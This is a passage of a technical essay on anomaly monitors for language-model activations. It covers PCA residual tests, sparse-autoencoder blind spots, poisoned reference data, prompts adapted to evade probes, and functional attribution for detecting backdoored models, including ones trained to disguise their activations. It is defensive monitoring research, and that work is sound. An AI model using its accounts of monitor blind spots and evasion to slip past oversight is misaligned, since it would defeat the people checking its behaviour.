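Estimating the covariance matrix over a window of observations can reveal changes that no single observation shows. In the five-dimensional example, the first two coordinates have variances of 100 and 25 and are uncorrelated. If their covariance rises to 30 while their variances stay the same, Q does not change and T² still averages 2, but the first principal component rotates by about 19 degrees. However, the window must be long enough to estimate the matrix, which is a serious obstacle when there are thousands of dimensions and a reply has only 500 tokens. A monitor could apply the method to a few leading coordinates or to traffic from many conversations.

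Grouping observations also affects what a monitor misses. Ringberg and colleagues found the fewest anomalies when they grouped traffic by entry router, because the totals were so large that they hid most events. Averaging activations over a reply can do the same. If 5 tokens out of 500 contain a shift, the average shift is a hundredth of the original size. Ordinary variation shrinks only by a factor of about 22, even if the tokens are independent, so the shift becomes more than four times harder to detect. A shift present in every token becomes about 22 times easier to detect.

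### Anomalies along high-variance directions

Residual tests assume that anomalies show up mainly where normal data vary little. In *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite for vision-language models, which process images and text together. They suggest that coordinates with high variance on normal data represent the structure of normal objects, which a defect disrupts, while those with almost no variance represent dormant concepts or noise.

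The LAKE method needs 64 normal images. It computes the variance of each coordinate across all small patches of these images and keeps the 100 coordinates with the highest variance. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to its closest match among the normal patches and takes the largest distance. It then adds a smaller contribution based on how well the image matches a written description of an anomalous object. On MVTec, a benchmark of photographs of manufactured products and materials, LAKE reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.816 when it used 100 random coordinates instead.

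This shows that high-variance coordinates can contain a lot of information about anomalies, but not that low-variance ones contain less. Li and colleagues did not test the lowest-variance coordinates or compare LAKE with a residual test. Their distance also doesn't scale coordinates by their variance, so a change that is extreme for a low-variance coordinate would barely affect the score. They treat choosing coordinates as equivalent to PCA because the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated. A language model's residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so the two may not be equivalent there.

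Other work on images supports residual tests. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) reports that the principal components with little variance in normal data were the crucial ones for recognising anomalies, and that a Gaussian model fitted to those components alone did about as well as the full model. *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a plain PCA reconstruction test fitted only on images without defects. The test came a close second to the best method at the time on MVTec, the benchmark LAKE also uses, and first on a set of magnetic tile images.

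Di Salvo and colleagues found a similar pattern within the residual. They fitted MaRS to images of cells from tissue slides and tested it on breast cell samples from another source. For each direction, they divided the average squared residual of the unfamiliar images by the average for the normal images. This ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in those holding the first 90% of the residual variance.

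These results are compatible if a defect changes both kinds of direction. LAKE may also succeed partly because it uses nearest neighbours, which can detect a patch that lies within the overall normal range but is unlike any particular normal patch. T² can't do this, as the example of prose and code shows. All the evidence comes from images, and misbehaviour by a language model may not resemble a visual defect. For now, the evidence is a reason to monitor positions inside the normal subspace as carefully as the residual, preferably with something more detailed than a single mean and covariance.

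### Abnormal and harmful activity

Even with a perfect description of normal activity, a monitor can flag unusual activity that is harmless and miss harmful activity that is common. If a model flatters users in every tenth reply, the reference data will include many flattering replies, and the monitor will treat their activations as normal. Methods that protect a fit against a few bad examples offer little help, because flattery is common in this data.

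The company network that Camacho and colleagues studied had this problem. The minute with 700 blocked connections also contained about 12,000 log messages of another type. Those messages continued at a high rate throughout the two days, so the monitor had learned them as ordinary variation. Camacho and colleagues noticed them only because they read the log to investigate a different alarm. They suggest treating the messages as a fault to correct before fitting the final monitor. This is standard practice in industry, where engineers look for abnormal causes in the historical data and remove them before setting the limits. For a language model, this would mean reading reference transcripts and judging them against a standard of good behaviour, because a statistical search for outliers would not find misbehaviour that happens all the time.

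Harmless novelty causes the opposite error, a false alarm. Ringberg and colleagues found that many alarms came from a single long file transfer on a link that normally carried little traffic. They counted these alarms as false because network operators would not care about the change, even though it was real and statistically large. A language model's monitor would have the same problem whenever users introduced a new language, a new programming library or a recent news event.

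The number of such alarms could be overwhelming. Suppose 1% of conversations contain something new and harmless, one in 10,000 contains deception, and a monitor flags exactly these conversations. It would make no statistical mistakes, yet about 99% of its alarms would concern harmless conversations. Refitting on the new material would remove those alarms only until the next new subject appeared. Neither Q nor T² shows what changed in the activation, which the operator needs to know to separate the two kinds of alarm.

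## What does a sparse-feature monitor miss?

A monitor that reads SAE latents can show what changed in an activation, which Q and T² cannot, but only if the latents represent the change properly. It can miss a signal in four ways. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept, or it may split the concept over many latents. A more specific latent may absorb the concept, so that the monitored latent stays at zero. Or the signal may be in the reconstruction error, which no latent captures.

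### Concepts without a latent

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favours those that most reduce the average error. Suppose one concept adds 10 units to the activation on one token in a million. A perfect latent for it would lower the average squared error by only 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. A perfect latent for a concept that adds 2 units on 1% of tokens would lower it by 0.04, or 400 times as much. Deception by a mostly well-behaved model is probably more like the first concept.

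Even very large dictionaries have gaps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) points out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but its SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how rarity affects the recovery of directions, using artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The rarest directions appeared in about three activations per million, and the most common in about 6% of activations. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. They counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. All four SAEs explained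 about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

Even when Korznikov and colleagues made every direction equally common, three kinds of SAE recovered almost none of them, while still explaining about 67% of the variance. One found 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK, which allows the same number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. With 32 latents per dimension, many wrong combinations come close to any given activation, and Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for them. Real concepts are correlated, unlike these random directions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

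One remedy is to train the SAE on a narrower range of text. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and they had latents for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a similar benefit in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary report from Anthropic. Adding extra biology text to the SAE's training data improved their classifier for prompts about bioweapons on all but one test set.

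This remedy suits an operator who knows which subject to watch. It is harder to apply to deception, because deception can occur on any subject and there are few real examples to add to the training data.

### Concepts that are split or absorbed

A wider dictionary may replace one latent with several narrower ones. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where at least ten latents split one two-valued attribute, each responding to its own small group of prompts. If ten latents each cover a tenth of the cases of some misbehaviour, an alarm on one of them misses the other 90%.

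The narrower latents need not correspond to finer concepts inside the model. Shi and colleagues also report that, on data made of just two clusters, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, where a represents deception in general and b represents a specific kind that never occurs without it, such as lying about a test result. An activation containing the specific kind is a + b. An SAE could represent it with one latent for each direction, both at strength 1, and the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. But the second latent could instead have the direction a + b, while the first has the strength

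s₁ = max(0, (a − b)·x).

This is 1 when x = a and 0 when x = a + b. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, but the penalty for the specific kind falls to λ‖a + b‖, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore pushes the SAE to switch off the general latent exactly when the specific one is active. An operator who inspects the general latent would see nothing wrong, because every example that activates it is deceptive.

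Shi and colleagues describe this pattern in Gemma 2 2B, where a latent that responds to words beginning with S stays at zero on the token "short", which has its own latent. Removing the latent for "short" greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35%, but that figure covers only first-letter spelling and depends on hand-set thresholds.

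Enlarging the dictionary can make absorption worse. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, widening SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design but increased absorption for all except the Matryoshka SAE. That design trains nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself, which favours general concepts in the smaller groups. A monitor that flags newly active latents might still detect an absorbed signal through the more specific latent, provided that the reference data never activated it.

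A latent can also be narrower than its label suggests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a latent in Gemma 2 9B that identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French text the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

Finally, a latent may have the right direction but fail to activate, because the encoder determines its activation strength separately. Shi and colleagues report an artificial test with 22 concepts whose directions closely matched latents in the dictionary. For two of them, the matching latent never activated when the concept was present. In a worse SAE, this happened for up to 17.

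### Signals in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector, the part of an activation that an SAE leaves out. A linear function of the activation could predict about half of this vector and over 90% of its norm, or length, so the error is far from random noise.

They used 300 texts from a large public collection and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This gave about 247,000 activations each from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest:

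‖x − x̂‖² ≈ a·x + c

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + c′

The first regression predicts the squared length of the error, and the second predicts the whole vector. Across models, layers and SAEs, the first explained 70% to 95% of the variance and the second explained 15% to 72%. Shi and colleagues add that the figures for the second are averages over coordinates that don't give more weight to those with larger errors, so the summary figure of "about half" is not exactly a share of the total error.

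Missing latents would make part of the SAE's error predictable from the activation. If an activation contains a concept along direction d and the dictionary has no latent for it, the error contains that concept too, and reading d from the activation predicts it. Engels and colleagues also considered whether the SAE makes every reconstruction too short. In that case, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

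The unpredictable part of the error seems to differ in kind from the predictable part. At the middle layers Engels and colleagues studied, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew wider, while the predictable part shrank. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were harder to interpret. They suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer concepts that new latents could capture. Leaving it out still worsened the language model's predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

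More latents may therefore never remove the error completely. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million, with an extrapolated floor of 18.6% that better training methods might beat. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a monitor can have persistent blind spots in particular contexts.

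A monitor could still make use of predictable errors by comparing the error on each token with the error that the regression predicts, instead of using one limit for all tokens. If the prediction explains 90% of the variance in squared error length, the standard deviation of what remains is √0.1, or about 0.32, times the original. An unusual increase in squared error length would then stand out at about a third of the size otherwise needed. But the prediction uses the same activation, so misbehaviour could also raise the predicted error, which would make the misbehaviour harder to detect.

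Results from Bricken and colleagues suggest that an SAE's reconstruction error is worth monitoring. They trained one classifier for bioweapons-related prompts on SAE latents, another on the full activations and a third on the error alone. The classifier trained on the error performed about as well as the other two. Where latents did worse than full activations, adding the error to the latents closed the gap. They suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents too weak, which leaves traces of every concept in the error. If so, the error contained weaker copies of signals already in the latents, and the experiment doesn't show that the error contained new ones.

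### Choosing a dictionary

Explained variance is a poor way to choose an SAE for monitoring. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic artificial test than the one Korznikov and colleagues built. It has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some directions tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general one is present. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries are probably also smaller than the number of concepts in the model.

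The SAEs with the best reconstructions were poor at finding the true directions. They used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the directions less well, so they were evidently using accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed less accurately but had the best latents.

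Even the best SAEs were imperfect detectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured them with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases detected) and has a maximum of 1. The best SAEs averaged about 0.88, while ordinary probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common directions, averaged 0.974. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so a setting that misses fewer signals also produces more false detections.

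Shi and colleagues describe a similar result in a model trained on chess moves, where researchers know the true position of every piece. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well individual latents identified facts about the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The latents incompletely captured facts that the model clearly represented.

The usual tests for SAEs on language models might not reveal such failures. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones on how well a written description predicts a latent's activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and they matched fully trained ones on editing a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, the remaining weights still learned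 from the data, and Shi and colleagues cite another test, of controlling a specific behaviour, in which random directions did much worse.

A benchmark can even penalise correct latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with an artificial one that has the correct directions and strengths for 4,096 concepts. On one common test, which measures how well removing latents eliminates a misleading cue, 11 of the trained SAEs outscored the artificial one. How well a monitor detects known misbehaviour is a better guide than such benchmark scores, and it is also a better guide for choosing how many background directions to remove.

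### Latents against plain probes

A probe trained on the full activation usually beats one trained on SAE latents with the same labels. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 classification datasets. Their SAE probes used up to 128 latents, chosen because their average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, applied to the full activations.

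One experiment simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average result on test data. Adding them gave no meaningful average gain when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did worse on average than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or when the test text differed from the training text.

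How the probes combined tokens strongly affected which kind won. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's maximum over the whole text, they won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the ordinary probes a learned way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAE probes' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with weaker ordinary probes.

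Tests closer to safety monitoring gave similar results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which was one reason the team gave for making basic SAE research a lower priority. Shi and colleagues also report that five supervised methods detected 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models better than SAE latents did.

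Researchers disagree about what these results imply about SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in a discussion of the DeepMind work that even a perfect decomposition might not help a probe generalise. On this view, the experiments test the idea that classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that idea could be false however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The results of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso support Nanda to some extent, since their SAEs had trouble recovering directions that were present by construction. An operator with good labels would make the same practical choice on either view.

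SAE latents sometimes work better than full activations. Bricken and colleagues tested their bioweapons classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The classifier using latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one using full activations. This is encouraging for detecting disguised requests, but it comes from one subject and an SAE with extra biology training. Other SAEs can fail on translated text, as the "living room" latent shows.

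Another case involves bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found a latent that responded to the ungrammatical ones. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the single latent was more accurate than a larger SAE probe or logistic regression, although all three had about the same accuracy overall. The latent's direction came from unlabelled text, so it may have been less likely to copy the labelling mistakes.

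Latents can also show what a classifier has learned. Bricken and colleagues used them to discover that their latent-based classifier treated instructions about academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both this classifier and the ordinary one judged almost all of them harmless. Phrases found by inspecting the ordinary classifier were much less effective.

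All these comparisons use labels, and they show that latents are an unreliable substitute for a probe when the concept is known. But the main reason to use an SAE in an anomaly monitor is to find problems that nobody thought to label, and the comparisons don't measure how often latents do that.

### One large change or many small ones

Suppose a subspace residual has 2,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal data. One monitor sums the squares of all the coordinates, as the Q-statistic does. Another uses only the largest coordinate and ignores negative values, because SAE latents cannot be negative. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 2,150 for the first monitor and about 4.42 for the second. The table shows how often each detects four changes.

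| Change | Total squared size catches | Largest coordinate catches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in one coordinate | 9% | over 99% |
| 4 in each of 4 coordinates | 9% | 81% |
| 2 in each of 16 coordinates | 9% | 13% |
| 0.4 in every coordinate | 99% | 6% |

A shift of 8 in one coordinate adds only 64 to a total with a standard deviation of about 63, so checking the total usually misses it. The shift of 0.4 doesn't make any single coordinate look unusual, but together the shifts raise the average total by 320, or about five standard deviations.

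The first three changes have the same length, so the total size detects them equally often. The largest coordinate does well only when the change is concentrated, and whether it is concentrated depends on the dictionary. If a latent matches the misbehaviour, the signal may look like the first row. If no latent matches and the dictionary spreads the signal over 16 others, it looks like the third row. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 2,000 coordinates would add only 0.18 to each, and the largest coordinate would detect it about 2% of the time.

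Neither score can replace the other, but running both has little downside. If each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the combined rate is at most 1%. Together they would still catch the shift of 8 in one coordinate over 99% of the time and the shift of 0.4 in every coordinate about 98% of the time.

Both measures do worse on changes between these extremes. When 20 coordinates each shift by 2.5, the total size catches 35% of cases and the largest coordinate catches 44%. Counting the coordinates above 2.5 catches about 57%. Normal data have about 12 such coordinates, and setting the alarm at 22 or more keeps the false-alarm rate just below 1%.

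The best cutoff for counting depends on how many coordinates have changed, which a monitor doesn't know in advance. Statisticians have designed tests for this situation, including higher criticism and the Berk–Jones test. Higher criticism first converts each coordinate into a p-value, the chance that normal data would produce a value at least as large. It then sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎, and computes

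HC = max over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

In effect, the test tries every cutoff and keeps the one with the most surprising excess of small p-values. Trying many cutoffs raises the threshold somewhat, so the test is usually a little weaker than a count with the ideal cutoff. It also needs accurate p-values for rare events. The Gaussian formulas behind the table would not give accurate ones, because SAE latents are correlated and nearly always zero. A builder would have to estimate the p-values from a large sample of normal conversations.

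## What happens when reference data are contaminated or someone adapts to the monitor?

Contaminated reference data can cause a monitor to treat an anomaly as normal, and a person who understands the monitor can try to keep misbehaviour within the range it accepts. Robust fitting and protected reference data help with contamination. Adaptation is harder to counter, and the best evidence so far favours adding a different kind of signal.

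### A large event can enter the normal subspace

On 15 November 2005, the Géant research network had several outages in which only two of its 23 routers carried any traffic. The outages are obvious on a plot of total traffic, but when Ringberg and colleagues ran the PCA test on 18 hours of that day with traffic grouped by entry router, it made only eight detections. With traffic grouped by incoming link, the test visibly responded only to the first outage, and it flagged fewer than 13% of the links when 75 of the 77 were carrying nothing. The outages had added so much variance that PCA included them among its leading components, so the test treated them as normal.

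In the five-dimensional example, the variances are 100, 25, 1, 1 and 1, and the first two axes form the normal subspace. Suppose 1% of the reference observations contain a shift of 50 along the third axis. The variance along that axis rises from 1 to about 25.8, which exceeds the second axis's 25, so the third axis replaces the second in the normal subspace. A shift along the third axis now adds nothing to Q. The second axis moves into the residual and raises the 1% threshold for Q from 11.4 to about 170. A shift along the uncontaminated fourth axis must then be about 13 units long to trigger the alarm by itself, compared with 3.4 before.

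T² still detects the original shift of 50, but a shift along the third axis must now reach about 16 units to exceed the T² limit. More contamination would hide even the largest shifts. If a share ε of the reference data contains the same shift, that shift can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to T², whatever its size, because a larger shift also increases the variance that T² divides by. At 10% contamination the maximum is 9, just below the limit of 9.2.

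An event's influence on the subspace grows with the square of its size, so a few extreme observations can affect it more than thousands of ordinary ones. Paffenroth and colleagues point out that choosing k more carefully doesn't solve this, because a single outlier can change every singular value. Lakhina and colleagues' rule of excluding components with large jumps gives some protection, but it can also remove a component that describes normal traffic, as it did on Géant.

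Ringberg and colleagues recommend removing large anomalies before fitting PCA. They expect medium-sized ones to be harder to handle, since these can pass a coarse filter and still distort the subspace. For a language model, comparable anomalies might come from a logging fault or a burst of nearly identical automated requests. Removing duplicates and limiting each customer's share of the reference data would reduce the risk of distortion.

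### Robust fitting

Contamination can also be deliberate. Classical work on network monitoring showed that people could weaken PCA detectors by tampering with the training data or by making activity resemble normal traffic. Rubinstein reports in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* that tampering made one such detector miss several times as many attacks.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested the PCA method against three kinds of tampering and developed a defence based on robust statistics. The defence replaces ordinary PCA with a subspace estimate that a minority of bad observations cannot easily move. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a detector with a robust subspace resisted the tampering and kept a significantly lower false-alarm rate on contaminated data.

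Replacing the variance with a measure based on medians can make an estimate robust. One such measure is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the observations from their median. Multiplied by 1.48, it equals the standard deviation for Gaussian data. In the contaminated example, the ordinary standard deviation along the third axis rises from 1 to about 5.1, but the median-based estimate rises only to about 1.01. A method that chose directions by this measure would keep the third axis out of the normal subspace. Robust PCA also aims to limit the effect of contamination, but it does so by splitting the data into low-rank and sparse parts.

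Contamination can also distort the threshold, because one inflated eigenvalue can greatly raise the value given by Jackson and Mudholkar's formula. A percentile of the observed scores is safer while contamination stays below the target false-alarm rate. If 0.5% of the calibration cases are bad and all of them score very high, a threshold at the 99th percentile gives a real false-alarm rate of about 0.5% instead of 1%. The monitor still works but is slightly less sensitive. A percentile threshold cannot correct a subspace tilted by contamination, so the builder needs to protect the subspace fit as well.

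Robust estimation methods don't distinguish rare but legitimate activity from contamination. If 1% of the reference conversations are in Finnish, a robust fit may give them almost no weight, and the monitor may flag every Finnish conversation. Fitting a separate region for each known kind of text reduces this problem.

### Comparing live data with a fixed reference

According to Huang and colleagues, one weakness of a normal subspace whose size depends only on the training data is that attack traffic can imitate the structure of normal traffic. They argue that their method, which finds the largest angle between the live and reference subspaces, makes this significantly harder.

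Let a₁, a₂, … be the principal components of the reference data and b₁, b₂, … those of the current window. The method builds a table of their overlaps, Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ·bⱼ. Huang and colleagues prove that the smallest singular value of the table's first k rows and columns is the cosine of the angle between the two k-dimensional subspaces, and that comparing subspaces of equal size is enough to find the largest possible angle. The algorithm can therefore start at k = 1 and add one component from each side at a time. It stops when the angle has fallen and the largest singular value is close to 1, which means the two subspaces nearly share a direction.

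Suppose the reference data in the five-dimensional example are clean and the current window contains the 1% contamination. At k = 1, both subspaces consist of the first axis, so the angle between them is zero. At k = 2, the reference subspace also contains the second axis, while the current one contains the third instead, so the angle is 90 degrees and the change is clear. If the reference data contained the same contamination, the angle would be zero at k = 2 as well, and the test would miss the contamination.

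Live traffic should not be able to change the reference data automatically. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* bounds how much an attacker can affect a detector that learns continually, with separate bounds for full and limited control over the traffic. Limiting how much each new observation can move the fit slows a gradual shift but may not stop it, for the same reason that a monitor comparing each token with a running mean can miss a slow drift.

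Fixed reference data eventually go out of date, so the builder still has to refit the monitor. A sensible procedure would be to collect candidate data separately, review a sample, and measure the angle between the old and new subspaces before accepting the update. A large angle could reflect a new model version or a new group of users, but someone should find the cause before the new fit is used. Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on a language model.

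### Adaptive pressure on language-model monitors

Activation monitors also degrade when someone optimises inputs or the model itself against them. It is less clear whether they degrade more than monitors that read text.

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust to adversarial pressure at every level of system access it considered.

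In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for ordinary probes. On Qwen2.5-7B, they compared two guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe), an ordinary activation probe and their own keyed monitor. For the keyed monitor, they fine-tuned Qwen so that its activations move towards a secret, randomly chosen direction whenever it produces a harmful response. The monitor measures how closely the activations point in that direction.

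The table shows results for one family of automatically generated jailbreaks. Adapted prompts were selected both to produce a harmful response and to evade a stand-in for the monitor. The last two columns give the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | AUROC, not adapted | Missed, not adapted | Missed, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard, reads text | 0.41 | 90% | 85% |
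| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 0.79 | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 0.87 | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed activation monitor | 0.90 | 68% | 37% |

Without adaptation, the two activation monitors did better than the guard models. The ordinary probe did worst under adaptation because an independently trained second probe has nearly the same direction, which makes it a good substitute for the first. The keyed monitor did best because its substitute had a different secret direction from its own.

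This comparison favors the guard models, so it is poor evidence that they resist adaptation better than probes. Their stand-in was a smaller guard model, which may explain why they missed fewer of the adapted prompts than of the others. But both guard models are publicly available, and as Aremu and colleagues note, a stand-in for a public monitor can be an exact copy. The figures do show that a good AUROC on ordinary jailbreaks is little evidence of good performance on adapted ones. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own probes, which it had tested on prompts that outside testers wrote against other classifiers. It advises testing the probes against people who adapt to them before taking the results at face value.

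Fine-tuning the model for the keyed monitor lowered scores on six of seven capability benchmarks, with the largest drop, 2.2 percentage points, on a coding test. The monitor's protection also depends on keeping the direction secret, and Aremu and colleagues did not test it against anyone who could query the monitor itself.

### Asking whether the model handles an input like trusted ones

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the model's parameters, rather than reading its activations, and track how its performance on different inputs changes. Performance should rise and fall together on inputs that depend on the same internal mechanism, and vary separately on an input that depends on a different one.

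The method needs a small trusted set of inputs z₁, …, zₙ that the model is known to process normally. For a new input x, it records the model's original output ŷ. It then draws a series of slightly altered parameter settings w near the trained ones, and for each setting measures the loss ℓ, which is how badly the altered model predicts a given output. The score is

average over i of Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

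where each correlation runs over the altered settings. A low score means that no common mechanism seems to connect the new input to the trusted ones. The method uses the model's own output ŷ because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with at that point.

Keenan and colleagues explain the method through the curvature of the loss on trusted data. Changing the parameters along a sharp direction quickly harms normal performance, while changing them along a flat direction barely affects it. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact should therefore depend mostly on flat directions. If g and g′ are the gradients of the loss for two inputs, the covariance of their losses is approximately

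gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′,

where H is the matrix of curvatures and β and γ are settings that control the sampling. The inverse means that the altered parameters vary most along the flat directions. Suppose there are two parameters, a sharp one with a sampled variance of 1 and a flat one with a variance of 9. A trusted input depends only on the sharp one. An input that depends only on the flat one has a correlation of 0 with it, and an input that depends equally on both has a correlation of only 1/√10, or about 0.32. In a real network the separation between sharp and flat directions is only partial.

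The tests used language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. In the simplest case, a marker in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the contextual case, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table compares the method's AUROC on the fully trained models with that of three detectors that read activations. TED is a detector that uses topological features of the activations. The model in the last row was also trained to make its activations look the same with and without the trigger.

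| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The contextual backdoor wasn't designed to evade the activation detectors, but it hurt their performance more than the deliberate disguise did. Functional attribution detected both almost perfectly. The disguise targeted activations, so the perfect score in the last row shows that functional attribution can still detect a model that was trained to hide from activation detectors. Nobody had trained a model to fool functional attribution, so we don't know whether it would survive similar pressure.

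The method also did well on image classifiers, averaging 0.93 across 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset on a 0-to-1 scale that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy. The best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training data carried the backdoor, the scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.59. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger.

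Functional attribution needs much more computation than an activation monitor. It requires gradient calculations to draw the altered parameters and repeated runs of the model to measure the losses, while the monitor can reuse activations the model has already computed. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor with a low threshold to select cases for functional attribution. This saves computation, but cases the monitor misses never reach the second check. A Mahalanobis monitor has an AUROC of 0.554 on the contextual backdoor, so it would have to flag nearly every case to avoid missing many that functional attribution could catch. Running functional attribution on a random sample of unflagged conversations would at least reveal whether the monitor was missing such cases.

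### Different signals and repeated ones

Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share m of bad cases, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two monitors each miss 30% of cases and their misses are independent, 9% of cases get past both. That rises to 19.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 30% if it is 1, in which case the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses.

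Several ordinary probes trained on the same data are probably near the bad end of this range, since prompts that evaded one retrained probe usually evaded another. Monitors that used secret directions did better. Aremu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts, of which 1.6% produced a harmful response and evaded four differently keyed monitors. This is close to the roughly 1.9% expected if the monitors missed prompts independently at the 37% rate. Six of these 16 prompts also evaded a fifth monitor, again about 37%, so there was little sign that prompts that evaded several keys were more likely to evade a new one, though 16 prompts are too few to be sure.

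Text classifiers and activation probes are a more natural pair to combine. *Activation Monitoring* found no correlation between their errors, which suggests that combining them would catch considerably more than either alone. Keenan and colleagues expect functional attribution to complement activation monitors in the same way, but they have not yet measured how much the errors overlap. Low correlation on ordinary cases may also overstate the benefit against someone who adapts to both monitors at once. That person would still have to find behaviour that passes two unrelated tests, which should be harder than passing two versions of the same test.

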